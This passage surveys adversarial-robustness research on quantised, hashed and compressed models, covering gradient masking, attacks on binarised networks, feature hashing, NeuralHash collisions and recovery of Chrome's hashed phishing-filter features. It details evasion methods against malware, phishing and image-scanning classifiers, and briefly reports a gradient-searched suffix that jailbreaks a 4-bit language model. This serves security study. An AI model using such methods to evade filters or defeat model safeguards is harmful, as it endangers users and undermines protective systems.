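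They tested the defence only with FGSM and a version of FGSM adapted to hashed networks, so there was no black-box result to compare. An adaptive attacker could probably remove the defence. It leaves no weight in the layer between −τ and τ, so the attacker can read τ from the gap in the saved weights. Subtracting τ from the magnitude of every weight restores the original layer and its gradients.

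### Tanh quantisation and Defensive Quantization

Another 2018 defence, by Rakin and colleagues, passed activations through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends, and then rounded them. Lin, Gan and Han (2019) re-implemented it in *Defensive Quantization* with 2-bit activations and adversarial training on CIFAR10. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly under PGD. For the black-box column, they made the adversarial examples on a separately trained network.

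| Network | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Tanh, 2-bit activations | 71.0 | 61.6 |
| ReLU6, 2-bit activations | 48.9 | 59.4 |

The tanh network was 20 points more accurate than the full-precision one under white-box attack, but four points less accurate under black-box attack. Its black-box accuracy was also lower than its white-box accuracy, which is the main sign of masking. Lin and colleagues used the same rounding with ReLU6, a simpler function that sets negative values to zero and caps the rest at 6, and found no sign of masking and no protection. The tanh network's apparent gain therefore seems to have come from the flat ends of the tanh curve.

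They went on to argue that ordinary quantisation makes networks easier to fool. Rounding removes some small disturbances but enlarges others. With steps of 0.1, the values 0.17 and 0.18 both become 0.2, but 0.149 and 0.151 become 0.1 and 0.2, so a difference of 0.002 grows to 0.1. An attacker's changes grow as they pass through the layers, and by the later layers many are large enough to cross a rounding boundary. In an image classifier without adversarial training, 4-bit rounding lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by less than one point. Under an FGSM attack with ε = 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, it lowered accuracy from 39.3% to 19.0%.

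Defensive Quantization adds a training penalty on layers that amplify differences between inputs. The penalty limits the network's Lipschitz constant, which keeps the attacker's changes small enough for rounding to remove some of them. In the same FGSM test, the best quantised network reached 51.8%, and a full-precision network trained with the same penalty reached 49.1%. Nearly ten points of the improvement therefore came from the penalty and fewer than three from rounding.

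Much of this disappeared under a stronger attack, PGD at ε = 8, where Defensive Quantization alone left 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for an ordinary network. Adversarial training with PGD gave 44%, and combining it with Defensive Quantization gave 50%. Lin and colleagues wrote that their method also consistently improved black-box robustness, but in their CIFAR10 results it lowered accuracy under black-box PGD from 64% to 50% when used without adversarial training.

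### Attacks that do not need the gradient

If masked gradients explain the failed attacks, an attack that never uses gradients should do better. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) tested this on networks quantised to 1 to 4 bits in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR10 images that their full-precision and 1-bit networks classified correctly.

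| Attack | Uses gradients | Full precision | Binarised weights | Binarised weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89 | 88 | 79 |
| BIM | Yes | 7 | 7 | 66 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Yes | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| SPSA | No | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| ZOO | No | 0 | 0 | 56 |

BIM is an iterated form of FGSM, close to PGD. It barely worked on the fully binarised network, which would look very robust if BIM were the only attack tested. SPSA estimates a direction from the model's outputs after random changes to the whole image. With the same limit on the size of the changes, SPSA reduced the network's accuracy to 16%. Binarising only the weights gave no protection against any of the attacks.

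The ZOO result shows that black-box attacks can fail for much the same reason as white-box ones. ZOO changes one colour value at a time slightly and measures the change in output. On a staircase, the output usually stays the same, but near an edge it jumps, so the estimated slope is either zero or far too large. An evaluator who tried only BIM and ZOO would have missed the problem.

The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded even though it uses gradients. Bernhard and colleagues credited the straight-through estimator. The attack also works on the scores before the softmax, so large scores do not shrink its gradient. Its figures are not directly comparable with those of the other attacks because it limits changes differently and altered some pixels more.

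*Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) had already presented an attack designed for these networks. It searched for an adversarial example by integer optimisation, which does not need a gradient. According to Bernhard and colleagues, this worked well on handwritten digits but needed too much computation for large networks.

### Rescaling the outputs

In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) found a solution that takes much less computation. They binarised every layer of several standard image classifiers and attacked them with PGD, using 20 steps and ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR10 images that two of these designs, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, classified correctly. A restart repeats the attack from another random starting point near the image.

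| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | PGD, rescaled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binarised weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binarised weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binarised weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
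| VGG-16, binarised weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 |

Adversarial examples made on the full-precision network fooled the binarised networks more often than direct white-box attacks did, and adding steps to the white-box attack did not help. These results cast doubt on the binarised networks' apparently substantial robustness to ordinary PGD, which persisted even with 20 restarts. One check failed to detect gradient masking, because raising ε increased the success rate as it would on a model without masking. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this increase to PGD's random initial step.

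They traced the failure to the end of the network. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a product of two parts:

∇ₓL = (p − y) · J

Here J measures how fast each output score changes with each input feature. The error signal, p − y, is the difference between the predicted probabilities p and the correct answer y, which has a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the error signal is close to zero, the gradient is too, however sensitive the scores are to the input.

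Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class scores 20 higher than the other. The softmax gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²⁰), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ below 1, and this difference is the size of the error signal. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic they would work even with a signal this small. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 1, which makes the correct class's error exactly zero. If the score gap is much above 100, the other class's error also becomes zero, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction.

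The attacker can fix this by multiplying all the scores by a positive number β before the softmax. With β = 0.1, the gap of 20 becomes 2, and the correct class's probability becomes 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The error signal rises to 0.12. The scaling also multiplies J by 0.1, but the gradient is still about six million times larger than before. Scaling doesn't change which score is higher, so each image keeps its label. An adversarial example that the attacker finds on the rescaled copy therefore also works on the original network.

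Making β too small would shrink the gradient again, so Gupta and Ajanthan proposed two ways to choose it. The first sets β according to how strongly the scores respond to the input, then lowers it if necessary to keep the correct class's probability no higher than 0.99. The second tries a range of values and picks the one at which the gradient changes most when the input changes. The table uses the first method, and the second worked about as well. Both reduced the accuracy of all five designs with binarised weights to 0.00% on CIFAR10. On CIFAR100, a harder set with 100 classes, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%.

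An attacker would not have needed this trick. PGD with a loss based on differences between scores also reduced the weight-binarised ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.00%, and Square Attack, a black-box method, reduced it to 0.41%. The fully binarised version did a little better, at 4.57% and 21.45% respectively.

Rescaling made PGD only slightly more effective against adversarially trained networks. A full-precision ResNet-18 classified 48.7% of the images correctly under ordinary PGD and 47.2% under the rescaled attack, while one binarised version classified 41.3% and 40.7% correctly. The robustness from adversarial training was evidently real, although binarisation reduced it by several percentage points.

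These results seem to conflict with those of Bernhard and colleagues, who found no masking when they binarised only the weights. This is probably because they left the first and last layers at full precision, which kept the output scores at a normal size. Gupta and Ajanthan also found no masking in binarised networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Developers usually keep the first and last layers of those networks at full precision and add scaling factors in between, and ordinary PGD succeeded completely against them. Weight rounding therefore masks gradients only when it also inflates the outputs.

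### Quantised models since 2025

The 8-bit format common on phones rounds values far less coarsely than binarisation. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested it on small networks that infer from brain recordings which of four movements a person is imagining. Under PGD, one network classified 22.8% of the recordings correctly at full precision and 22.6% at 8 bits. The 8-bit version also classified 22.8% correctly when attacked with adversarial examples made on the full-precision version. This black-box attack was no more effective than the direct one, so there was no sign of masking. *AERIAL* ran these attacks on a simulated 8-bit network that supplies gradients, and the simulation matched a real device on about 95% to 98% of predictions.

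Quantising to 2 or 4 bits still appears to give some protection. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers, found that low-bit networks kept more accuracy than 32-bit ones when ε was small, but lost it faster as ε grew. The paper attributes this to low precision distorting the gradients and making them numerically unstable, which again sounds more like masking than robustness. Adversarial patches, which replace a small area of the image with a conspicuous pattern, still worked on the low-bit networks when made on a 32-bit one.

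Attacks on language models alter the text of a prompt instead of colour values. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) compared 12 code-generating models before and after quantisation, using prompts with altered characters, words or sentences. The quantised model was more robust in 51.59% of the comparisons and the original in 42.86%, with no difference in the rest. Which version was more robust depended on the model and the set of tasks, so quantisation did not consistently improve or reduce robustness.

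Other researchers are more pessimistic. Huang and colleagues argue that rounding errors in each layer can reinforce an attacker's changes until the model's output is different, much as Lin and colleagues found in image classifiers. *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for quantised language models, calls these models "especially vulnerable" to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse). The comparison of code models does not support such a general claim, although it did not test jailbreaks.

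Agnihotri and colleagues used gradients from their copy of the 4-bit Qwen3-4B to search for a single piece of text that, when added to many harmful requests, would make the 4-bit model comply while the original still refused. They then tested the text on 426 requests not used in the search. The 4-bit model's compliance rate was 8.22 percentage points higher than the original's without the added text, and 13.62 points higher with it.

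They call this effect modest, and most of it came from the original model becoming more cautious. Its compliance fell from 35.9% to 32.6%, while the 4-bit model's rose only from 44.1% to 46.2%. A cruder measure, which counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, put the 4-bit model at 80%, but many of those answers contained little harmful content. The attack experiment covered one model, and the researchers did not look for text that would defeat only the full-precision version. Each version may therefore have weaknesses the other lacks, and quantisation may change which prompts work without making the model much easier or harder to attack overall.

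## Feature hashing: mapping inputs and weights into shared slots

Pruning and quantisation change a model's weights but not the names of its input features. A pruned spam filter still needs a dictionary that matches each word to its weight, and anyone who opens the file can read that dictionary. Feature hashing removes the dictionary, so it looks more like obfuscation than the other two methods do.

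### The hashing trick

Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, built a spam filter from 3.2 million emails that contained 40 million different words. To avoid storing a dictionary of that size, they used two hash functions. The function h assigns each feature j to one of m slots, and the function ξ gives it a sign, +1 or −1. Slot i then holds

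φᵢ(x) = Σ ξ(j) xⱼ, summed over all features j with h(j) = i

Here xⱼ is the value of feature j, such as the number of times a word occurs. The filter learns one weight per slot instead of one per word.

The table shows a toy filter with six words and three slots, and a message that contains "free" twice and "lunch", "prize" and "click" once each.

| Word | Slot h(j) | Sign ξ(j) | Count xⱼ | Added to slot |
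|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| lunch | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| prize | 2 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| invoice | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| meeting | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| click | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

"Free" and "lunch" collide in slot 1, which holds 2 − 1 = 1. The hashed message is (1, 1, −1). A message with "free", "invoice" and "click" once each gives the same three numbers, so the filter can't distinguish the two messages.

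The filter still works because collisions cancel out on average. A linear filter's score is an inner product, which means that the filter multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Suppose a filter without hashing had weights v, and a developer hashed both v and the message x. The new score would be

⟨φ(v), φ(x)⟩ = Σ vⱼxⱼ + Σ ξ(j)ξ(k) vⱼxₖ

where the second sum covers pairs of different words j and k that share a slot. The first sum is the original score, because a sign multiplied by itself is always 1. For a colliding pair, the two signs are as likely to differ as to agree, so the second sum averages zero over all choices of the hash functions.

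Weinberger and colleagues proved that, for vectors of length 1, the variance of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of slots, so four times as many slots halve the typical error. However, if a single feature has a very large value, one collision with it can badly distort the result. Most emails use only a tiny share of all words, so serious collisions within one message are rare. The real filter worked as well with 4.2 million slots, each shared by about ten words, as it did with 67 million.

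Hashing also helped spam filters handle deliberate misspellings. Filters with limited memory used to drop rare words, so spammers misspelled the words most likely to identify their messages as spam. A hashed filter maps every misspelling to a slot and can learn from it.

### HashedNets

Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick*, applied the same idea to the connections inside a network. In their design, HashedNets, a hash of a connection's position determines which stored value it uses. The weight between input j and unit i is

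Vᵢⱼ = ξ(i, j) · w_h(i,j)

where w is a short list of stored values and h(i, j) picks one of them. Their illustration is a network with four inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. It has 24 connections but stores only six numbers, three for each layer.

Sharing weights in this way amounts to feature hashing inside the network. If the connections from inputs a₁ and a₃ to a unit share the value 3.2 and a positive sign, they contribute 3.2a₁ + 3.2a₃ to the unit. This equals 3.2(a₁ + a₃), so the two inputs are in effect added together in one slot and then multiplied by the shared weight.

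The six numbers alone would be of little use to an attacker, because the list doesn't include their positions in the network. But the device has to compute h(i, j) whenever it runs the network, so the hash function is on the device too. Chen and colleagues used xxHash, which is open source. An attacker with the whole program can expand the six numbers into 24 weights and run backpropagation, as the developers did in training. Unlike rounded activations, shared weights do not flatten the gradient, although the large weights that Liu and colleagues found in hashed networks may partly mask it.

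Developers of language models still use hashing to save space. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) describes a memory that looks up short sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion pairs, too many to give each its own table entry, so the memory hashes them. It uses several hash functions because two sequences that collide under one will probably not collide under another. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) found that giving each token several hash values prevents collisions better than adding slots does. According to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), a collision makes one stored vector represent several sequences, and developers can reduce collisions by choosing the table size carefully. All three papers treat collisions as harmful and try to minimise them,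 which also reduces any ambiguity that might have helped hide the model's workings from an attacker.

### What the holder of the hash can read

Suppose training gives the three slots of the toy spam filter the weights 0.8, 0.5 and −1.2. Someone who sees only these numbers can't tell which words count as signs of spam. Even someone who knows the hash functions can't tell whether slot 2 has a positive weight because of "prize" or because of "invoice".

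The filter has to hash every word it receives, so its code includes h and ξ. The spammer can run them on any word to work out how it changes the score, without knowing why it has that effect. "Lunch" goes to slot 1 with a minus sign, so each occurrence changes the score by −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. Each "meeting" changes it by −0.5. The message in the table scores 0.8 + 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.5, above the threshold of zero. Adding "lunch" and "meeting" twice each lowers the score to −0.1, and the message gets through.

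These effects are exact, because ξ(j) times the weight of slot h(j) is the gradient of the score with respect to xⱼ. They also include the effect of every collision. For example, adding "lunch" lowers the score even if it does so only because "lunch" shares a slot with "free" and has the opposite sign.

Collisions therefore give the spammer extra options. Every string maps to a slot, even one that never appeared in the training emails, so the spammer can invent strings until one maps to a useful slot. With 4.2 million slots, finding a string that maps to a given slot with a given sign takes about 8.4 million attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can make in seconds.

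An attacker can also hash a whole dictionary and list the effect of every word in it. The list does not show whether a word was in the training data, because the filter returns a weight for any word. Some models replace a feature's name with a cryptographic digest, the output of a one-way function such as SHA-256. An attacker can guess these names in the same way, but here a match confirms the guess.

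Some researchers have designed hashed models so that people can read them. *Sketching Linear Classifiers over Data Streams* (2017) presents the Weight-Median Sketch, which keeps several hashed versions of a classifier's weights. Two features that collide in one version usually occupy different slots in another, so someone who has the model can compare the versions and recover the most heavily weighted features.

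### Deliberate collisions in Secret Vector Machines

Collisions can also hide users' data from the company that trains a model, as in *Privacy-Preserving Classification with Secret Vector Machines* (Hartmann, Modi and colleagues, 2020). Each user's device receives the current weights, works out how its own data would change them, and sends only those changes to the company's server. The researchers assumed that the server might be malicious.

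In a test on tweets, the researchers hashed 96 million words into about 96,000 slots, or about 1,000 words per slot. They calculated that the chance of even one word having a slot to itself was below 5 × 10⁻⁴²⁷. When the server receives a change to one slot, it can't identify which of the words in that slot the user wrote. Accuracy at predicting a user's gender fell only from 75.2% to 74.7%.

Hashing alone would not protect the users, and the scheme depends on several other conditions:

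- The hash must depend on a random value that the server can neither predict nor choose. Otherwise the server could pick a hash that gives a sensitive word its own slot.
- Each device must split its changes into single entries and send them at random times through an anonymity network, so that the server can't reassemble one user's data.
- The entries must not act as fingerprints. The researchers chose a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, because each entry it produces is just +1 or −1. Logistic regression would produce fractions that could identify a user.
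- Devices must check that the server sends everyone the same weights, and users must be able to inspect the code on their devices.
- The data must have very many features, since hashing a small set could make the classifier much less accurate.

The scheme can still fail if only one user sends changes in a round. The server can then link all the entries to each other, and if it already has that user's features from another source, it can work out their label.

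None of this hides the model, because the server and all the devices have the weights. A slot's weight applies equally to all 1,000 words in it, so collisions prevent the server from learning which word a user wrote, but they don't stop anyone from learning how a given word would affect the score.

### HashTran-DNN

Feature hashing assigns similar feature names to unrelated slots. A locality-sensitive hash instead tends to give similar inputs the same output, so it might remove an attacker's small changes before they reach the network. In *HashTran-DNN*, Li, Baral and colleagues (2018) put such a hash in front of a network that detects Android malware. They described each app by 13,596 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests.

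The simpler of their two hashes picks K features at random and outputs their values. Repeating this many times turns each app into a set of short vectors. If an attacker changes ε of the n features without knowing which ones the hash picks, each vector stays the same with probability (1 − ε/n)ᴷ. With ε = 10 and K = 128, that probability is about 91%.

The other hash feeds randomly picked features into small decision trees and outputs the branch that the app reaches in each tree. The hash layer is therefore non-linear and has no gradient for an attacker to follow.

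Li and colleagues also added a denoising auto-encoder, a part of the network that learns to restore hashed vectors after random damage. If it restores an app's vectors poorly, the app is unlike the training data, and the system rejects it as adversarial.

The researchers tested four attacks, all of which only added features, because removing features could break the malware. JSMA uses gradients to choose which features to add. GD-KDE also follows gradients, but favours combinations that are common in harmless apps. Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Mimicry copies the features of a harmless app. For each piece of malware, the researchers tried 60 such apps and kept the most effective result.

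The table shows the percentage of apps each system classified correctly. The attack columns cover 496 altered malware samples. JSMA, GD-KDE and Carlini–Wagner could add at most 10 features, while Mimicry had no limit.

| System | No attack | JSMA | GD-KDE | Carlini–Wagner | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.5 | 58.4 | 51.1 | 57.3 | 13.0 |
| Adversarial training | 92.2 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 85.4 |
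| Simple hash and auto-encoder | 92.3 | 94.4 | 89.9 | 92.1 | 88.3 |
| Tree hash and auto-encoder | 91.7 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 92.9 |

Some figures are higher under attack than without one, probably because the researchers altered only malware that an ordinary network already recognised. Much of the performance came from the auto-encoder. Without it, the system with the simple hash scored between 53% and 71% under the four attacks, while the system with the tree hash scored 94% or 95% against three of them but only 74% against Mimicry.

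Li and colleagues made every adversarial example on an ordinary surrogate model with no hash layer or auto-encoder, then tested whether it also fooled the protected network. They call this setting grey-box because the attacker knows the training data and the features but not the defender's network. They did not adapt the attacks to the hashing, and they left white-box attacks to future work. The table shows that these examples transferred poorly, which is weak evidence that the protected network has few adversarial examples of its own.

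A white-box attacker would know which features the hash picks and could choose changes that affect as many vectors as possible, so the 91% estimate would no longer hold. The missing gradient is also a minor obstacle, because the attacker could replace the trees with a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues did with other defences, or add features one at a time and keep those that lower the malware score.

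### Learning the collisions from the answers

A developer might try to keep the hash secret, such as by running it on a server. Cohen, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Tricking the Hashing Trick*, studied how long such a secret lasts in CountSketch, a method closely related to feature hashing. CountSketch applies the hashing trick ℓ times with independent hash functions, producing a table of ℓ rows of slots called a sketch. An estimator uses the sketch to identify which input features are large.

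The attacker in their proof knows neither the hash functions nor the estimator. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker picks one feature and prepares many queries. Each query gives that feature a random value and adds noise, in the form of +1 or −1 on a large random set of other features.
2. For each query, the system answers only whether the chosen feature is large.
3. The noise in a query happens to collide with the chosen feature in a way that pushes its estimate slightly up or slightly down. An upward push makes a "yes" slightly more likely.
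4. The attacker adds together the noise from all the "yes" queries and subtracts the noise from all the "no" queries.

The small pushes add up in proportion to the number of queries, r, while the length of the combined noise vector grows only with √r. After about ℓ² queries, the combined noise makes the chosen feature appear large in the sketch, although its value is zero. With ℓ = 100, that is on the order of 10,000 queries.

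The attack works even if the system changes its estimator after every query, as long as the answers are usually correct, because correct answers inevitably reveal a little about the collisions. The best known estimator withstands about ℓ² queries, so an attack that works on every estimator can't be much faster than this one. The usual estimator, which takes the median of the rows, fails after only about ℓ queries.

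An input with few enough non-zero features is safe from this attack, because the sketch determines it completely. Cohen and colleagues also do not rule out a specialised estimator that would handle the final, misleading input correctly, and their proof does not cover the locality-sensitive hashes in HashTran-DNN.

Choosing a different hash may not help much. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, proved a similar limit for every fixed linear sketch, which is a fixed set of k weighted sums of the input. They studied systems that use the sketch to estimate the length of the input vector to within a constant relative error. After roughly k² queries, up to a logarithmic factor, an attacker can force errors in almost half the answers in some batch of queries. This holds even if the system knows the attack and changes how it computes answers from the sums after every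 answer.

An attacker whose copy of the model includes the hash functions needs no queries at all and can compute the collisions directly.

### NeuralHash

Researchers had access to both parts of Apple's NeuralHash, a neural network and the locality-sensitive hash applied to its output. Apple announced the system in 2021 to detect known images of child sexual abuse on users' devices before the images reached its iCloud storage. The network has 1.8 million weights and turns a picture into 128 numbers. A fixed matrix turns these into 96 numbers, and the sign of each gives one bit of a 96-bit hash. Pictures that look alike should get similar hashes.

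In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network and the matrix from a Mac. Taking the sign blocks the gradient, as rounding activations does, so to change a picture's hash they replaced this step with a smooth S-shaped curve and followed the curve's gradient. To give a picture a chosen hash, they used the 96 numbers from before the step and pushed each one towards the sign required for that hash.

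The attack changed the hash of all 10,000 test pictures, in about five steps on average and with barely visible alterations. A change of a single bit counted as success, but the attack also succeeded every time when more than half the bits had to flip. Another version altered only about 21 pixels per picture on average and worked on 98% of the pictures.

Forcing a collision took more steps, about 1,190 on average, and succeeded for 91% of the pictures. Each successfully altered picture had the same hash as an unrelated photograph of a dog. The researchers aimed for the closest of about 20,000 dog hashes, so matching one particular hash may be harder. An attacker could use such collisions to flood the system with false alarms or to frame someone by sending them harmless-looking pictures.

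The hashes also leaked some information about what the pictures showed. A classifier given only the hash chose the correct category from 85 options 8.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for random guessing. That accuracy is poor for a single picture, but someone with many hashes from one user might learn roughly what kinds of pictures the user keeps.

Some evasion needed no access to the network at all. Simply flipping a picture left to right changed 29% of the bits on average.

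Apple encrypted the list of hashes that the system looked for, so an attacker aiming for a collision would have to obtain a target hash another way, such as by hashing an image likely to be on the list. But the network itself had to run on the user's device, so Struppek and colleagues expect gradient-based evasion to remain possible against any system that scans pictures there.

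## Hashed feature names in Chrome's phishing filter

Hashing can also conceal a feature's name without merging it with other features. The best-documented case is a filter that Google built into Chrome to detect phishing pages, which imitate the login page of a bank or another trusted site to steal passwords. Google keeps a blocklist of known phishing sites, but a new site can steal passwords before Google adds it to the list, so the filter examines pages inside the browser.

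Google hashed the feature names in Chrome's phishing model "to make it harder for phishers to reverse engineer" it, according to a comment in Chromium's *client model.proto* (2011), the file that defines the model's format. Phishers can install Chrome, and anyone can read the comment and the code around it because Chromium, the project behind Chrome, is open source.

### How the filter scored a page

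In 2016, Liang, Su and colleagues at Renmin University of China reverse-engineered the filter. Their paper, *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, describes it as a local copy of a classifier that Google trained on its own servers, using about ten million web addresses from the previous three months. Google capped the number of addresses from any one domain, which made it hard for phishers to corrupt the training data, but they could still study the finished model.

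The filter used features of the page's address, such as its top-level domain (.com, for example); its structure, such as whether it had a password field; and its text, such as whether it contained a particular word or a phrase of up to five words. Most features had the value 1 if the page had them and 0 if it did not. A few were fractions, such as the share of links that led to other sites.

The model combined these features in 2,130 weighted rules. The first rule was a constant, and each of the others used between one and four features. The filter added up the rules as follows:

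z = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ · Vᵢ₁ · Vᵢ₂ · …, summed over rules i = 2 to 2,130

Here Wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and Vᵢ₁, Vᵢ₂ and so on are the values of its features. The filter multiplied these values, so a rule had no effect unless the page had every feature in the rule. The filter then turned z into a probability by logistic regression, as the first toy spam filter did. It flagged the page if the probability was at least 0.5, meaning z was at least zero.

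Chromium's *phishing classifier browsertest* (2012), which developers use to check the filter, contains a toy model with two rules. The first is a constant of −1. The second adds 1 if a page has a .net address, a link to phishing.com and the word "login". A page with all three gets z = −1 + 1 = 0, a probability of 50%, which is just enough for the filter to flag it. If the link goes to safe.com instead, the second rule no longer applies, so z is −1 and the probability falls to 27%.

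### Digests in place of names

Chrome's model file listed its weights openly but replaced each feature's name with its SHA-256 digest, a 256-bit number. A digest is easy to compute from a name, but the only known practical way to recover the name is to guess names and hash them. When a user opened a page, Chrome extracted the page's features, hashed their names the same way and looked for matches in the model.

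Hashing the feature names with SHA-256 kept every feature separate, unlike the hashing trick, because SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible digests and in practice no two names share one. Every score, and therefore the filter's accuracy, stayed the same. Hashing saved no space, since a 32-byte digest is longer than many of the names it replaced.

Someone who opened the file could see each rule's weight but not the names of the features it used. One rule that Liang and colleagues extracted lowered z by 1.27 if a page had two unnamed features, and another raised z by 2.52 if it had a single unnamed feature. But no two names shared a digest, so a guessed name whose digest matched one in the file was almost certainly right.

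### Guessing the names

Many of the filter's feature names consisted of a fixed label followed by a word from the page or its address. A comment in Chromium's source code gives the example "UrlDomain=chromium". An attacker who knows the labels only has to guess the words, which takes far fewer attempts than the roughly 10⁷⁷ needed to find an input with a particular SHA-256 digest by blind search.

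Liang and colleagues took a list of about 8,000 candidate top-level domains, put the label in front of each one, hashed the combined string and compared the result with all the unknown digests at once. This identified 69 features in about five minutes on a desktop computer. Using lists of real web addresses, one with over two million entries, they identified most of the other address and link features in less than half an hour.

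The words and phrases took longer to match. Text in seven languages produced 292 matches in 8.8 hours. The researchers then tried combinations of letters, and of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, which took another 16 hours and brought the total to 375.

| Kind of feature | Hashed names | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed names, readable in Chromium's code | 14 | 14 |
| Addresses and links | 563 | 426 |
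| Words and phrases | 432 | 375 |
| Total | 1,009 | 815 |

The researchers found the original names by guessing. They call this a collision attack, but they did not break SHA-256 or find different names with the same digest.

An optimisation in the filter made the guessing easier. Chrome hashed every word on a page with MurmurHash3, a faster function with 32-bit outputs, and ignored any word whose hash was not on a list in the model. Attackers could use the same list to discard guesses. There are about 200 billion strings of up to eight unaccented letters, and far too many pairs of them to test. If the list held 1,000 hashes, about one random string in 4.3 million would match, leaving roughly 50,000 strings and 2.5 billion pairs, which a desktop computer can hash in minutes or hours.

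Liang and colleagues argue that using longer phrases would not have helped Google much. At ten million hashes a second, trying all 10¹⁵ possible five-word phrases from a 1,000-word vocabulary would take more than three years. But a billion-word collection of text contains at most a billion five-word phrases, which take less than two minutes to hash. A phrase is useful to a phishing filter only if it occurs on real pages, so an attacker who collects enough similar pages will probably find it.

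Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, took their guesses from real phishing and legitimate websites instead of general text and letter combinations. Excluding the 14 fixed names, they recovered 878 of 995 features in about 12 hours, whereas Liang and colleagues had needed about 26 hours to recover 801. The additional names included Arabic words and terms containing numbers. The filter still had the same number of rules and features as in 2016, which suggests that Google had changed the list little, if at all.

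With their 815 names, Liang and colleagues could read every feature in 1,807 of the 2,130 rules, or 84.8%. They could partly read another 196, and 127 remained entirely hidden. The most influential rules were somewhat better concealed. The researchers could fully read 66 of the 100 rules with the largest positive weights and 77 of the 100 with the largest negative weights.

### Why a salt would not have stopped the search

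Websites that store passwords usually add a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. Even if the salt is public, it prevents attackers from preparing one table of digests to use against many sites, and it forces them to search separately for each user's password. Chrome's users all had the same model, so an attacker needed only one search anyway. If Chrome had used a salt, the attacker would have read it from the browser and included it in every guess, with almost no extra computation.

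A secret key would have had the same weakness. Chrome would have needed the key to hash a page's features, so the key would have had to be on the user's computer. Liang and colleagues read the weights and digests from the browser's memory with a debugger, and they could have read a key the same way. Chrome already hashed the word list with a value of this kind, a seed that changes MurmurHash3's outputs. Chromium's format file has a field for the seed in the model, next to the hashed words.

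Google could also have changed the salt with each update, but an attacker who already had 878 names could have rehashed them with the new salt in a fraction of a second and searched only for names added since.

A deliberately slow hash would have hindered Chrome more than the attacker. At 10 milliseconds per hash, an attacker would need about five and a half hours to make two million guesses, but would only have to do so once. On a page with 1,000 words and phrases, hashing would take the browser ten seconds. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, found that Chrome allowed only half a second for extracting a page's features.

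A secret hashing key kept on Google's server would have prevented offline guessing. But Chrome would then have had to send every page's features to the server for hashing, and Google might as well have run the whole classifier there.

Phishers also have an advantage over password crackers, because they write the pages that the filter examines. They know every feature of their own page, so they can hash the feature names and see which rules apply without searching a dictionary, even for names that nobody could guess.

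### How much the hidden names mattered

Liang and colleagues tested what a phisher could do with the recovered names. They took 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public collection, and made two altered copies of each. In one copy they added features that lowered the score, and in the other they removed features that raised it. Every copy got past the latest version of Chrome.

When the researchers added only structural features, a page needed 2.2 of them on average, and never more than six, to evade the filter. A page imitating Chase Bank started with a phishing probability of 99.86%. Adding six words or phrases reduced this to 27.84%, as z fell from about 6.6 to −1.0. Removing four words from the original page instead reduced the probability to 45.91%, just below the threshold.

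The filter read a page's code, which can contain a great deal that visitors never see, so a phisher could disguise a page from the filter without changing how it looked. Google's developers had expected such attacks to be limited or difficult, because they thought disguising a page would make it look less like the real site.

Lei and colleagues then measured how much an attacker gained from knowing the rules. They wrote three attacks and tested them on 305 phishing pages that the filter could detect. The first attack used the rules and their weights, the second used only the rules, and the third used neither, changing the page by trial and error guided by the filter's score. All three eventually worked on all 305 pages without altering their appearance. The table covers the 131 pages that the filter originally gave a probability of at least 90% but less than 100%. For the third attack, it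 covers only changes to elements already on the page.

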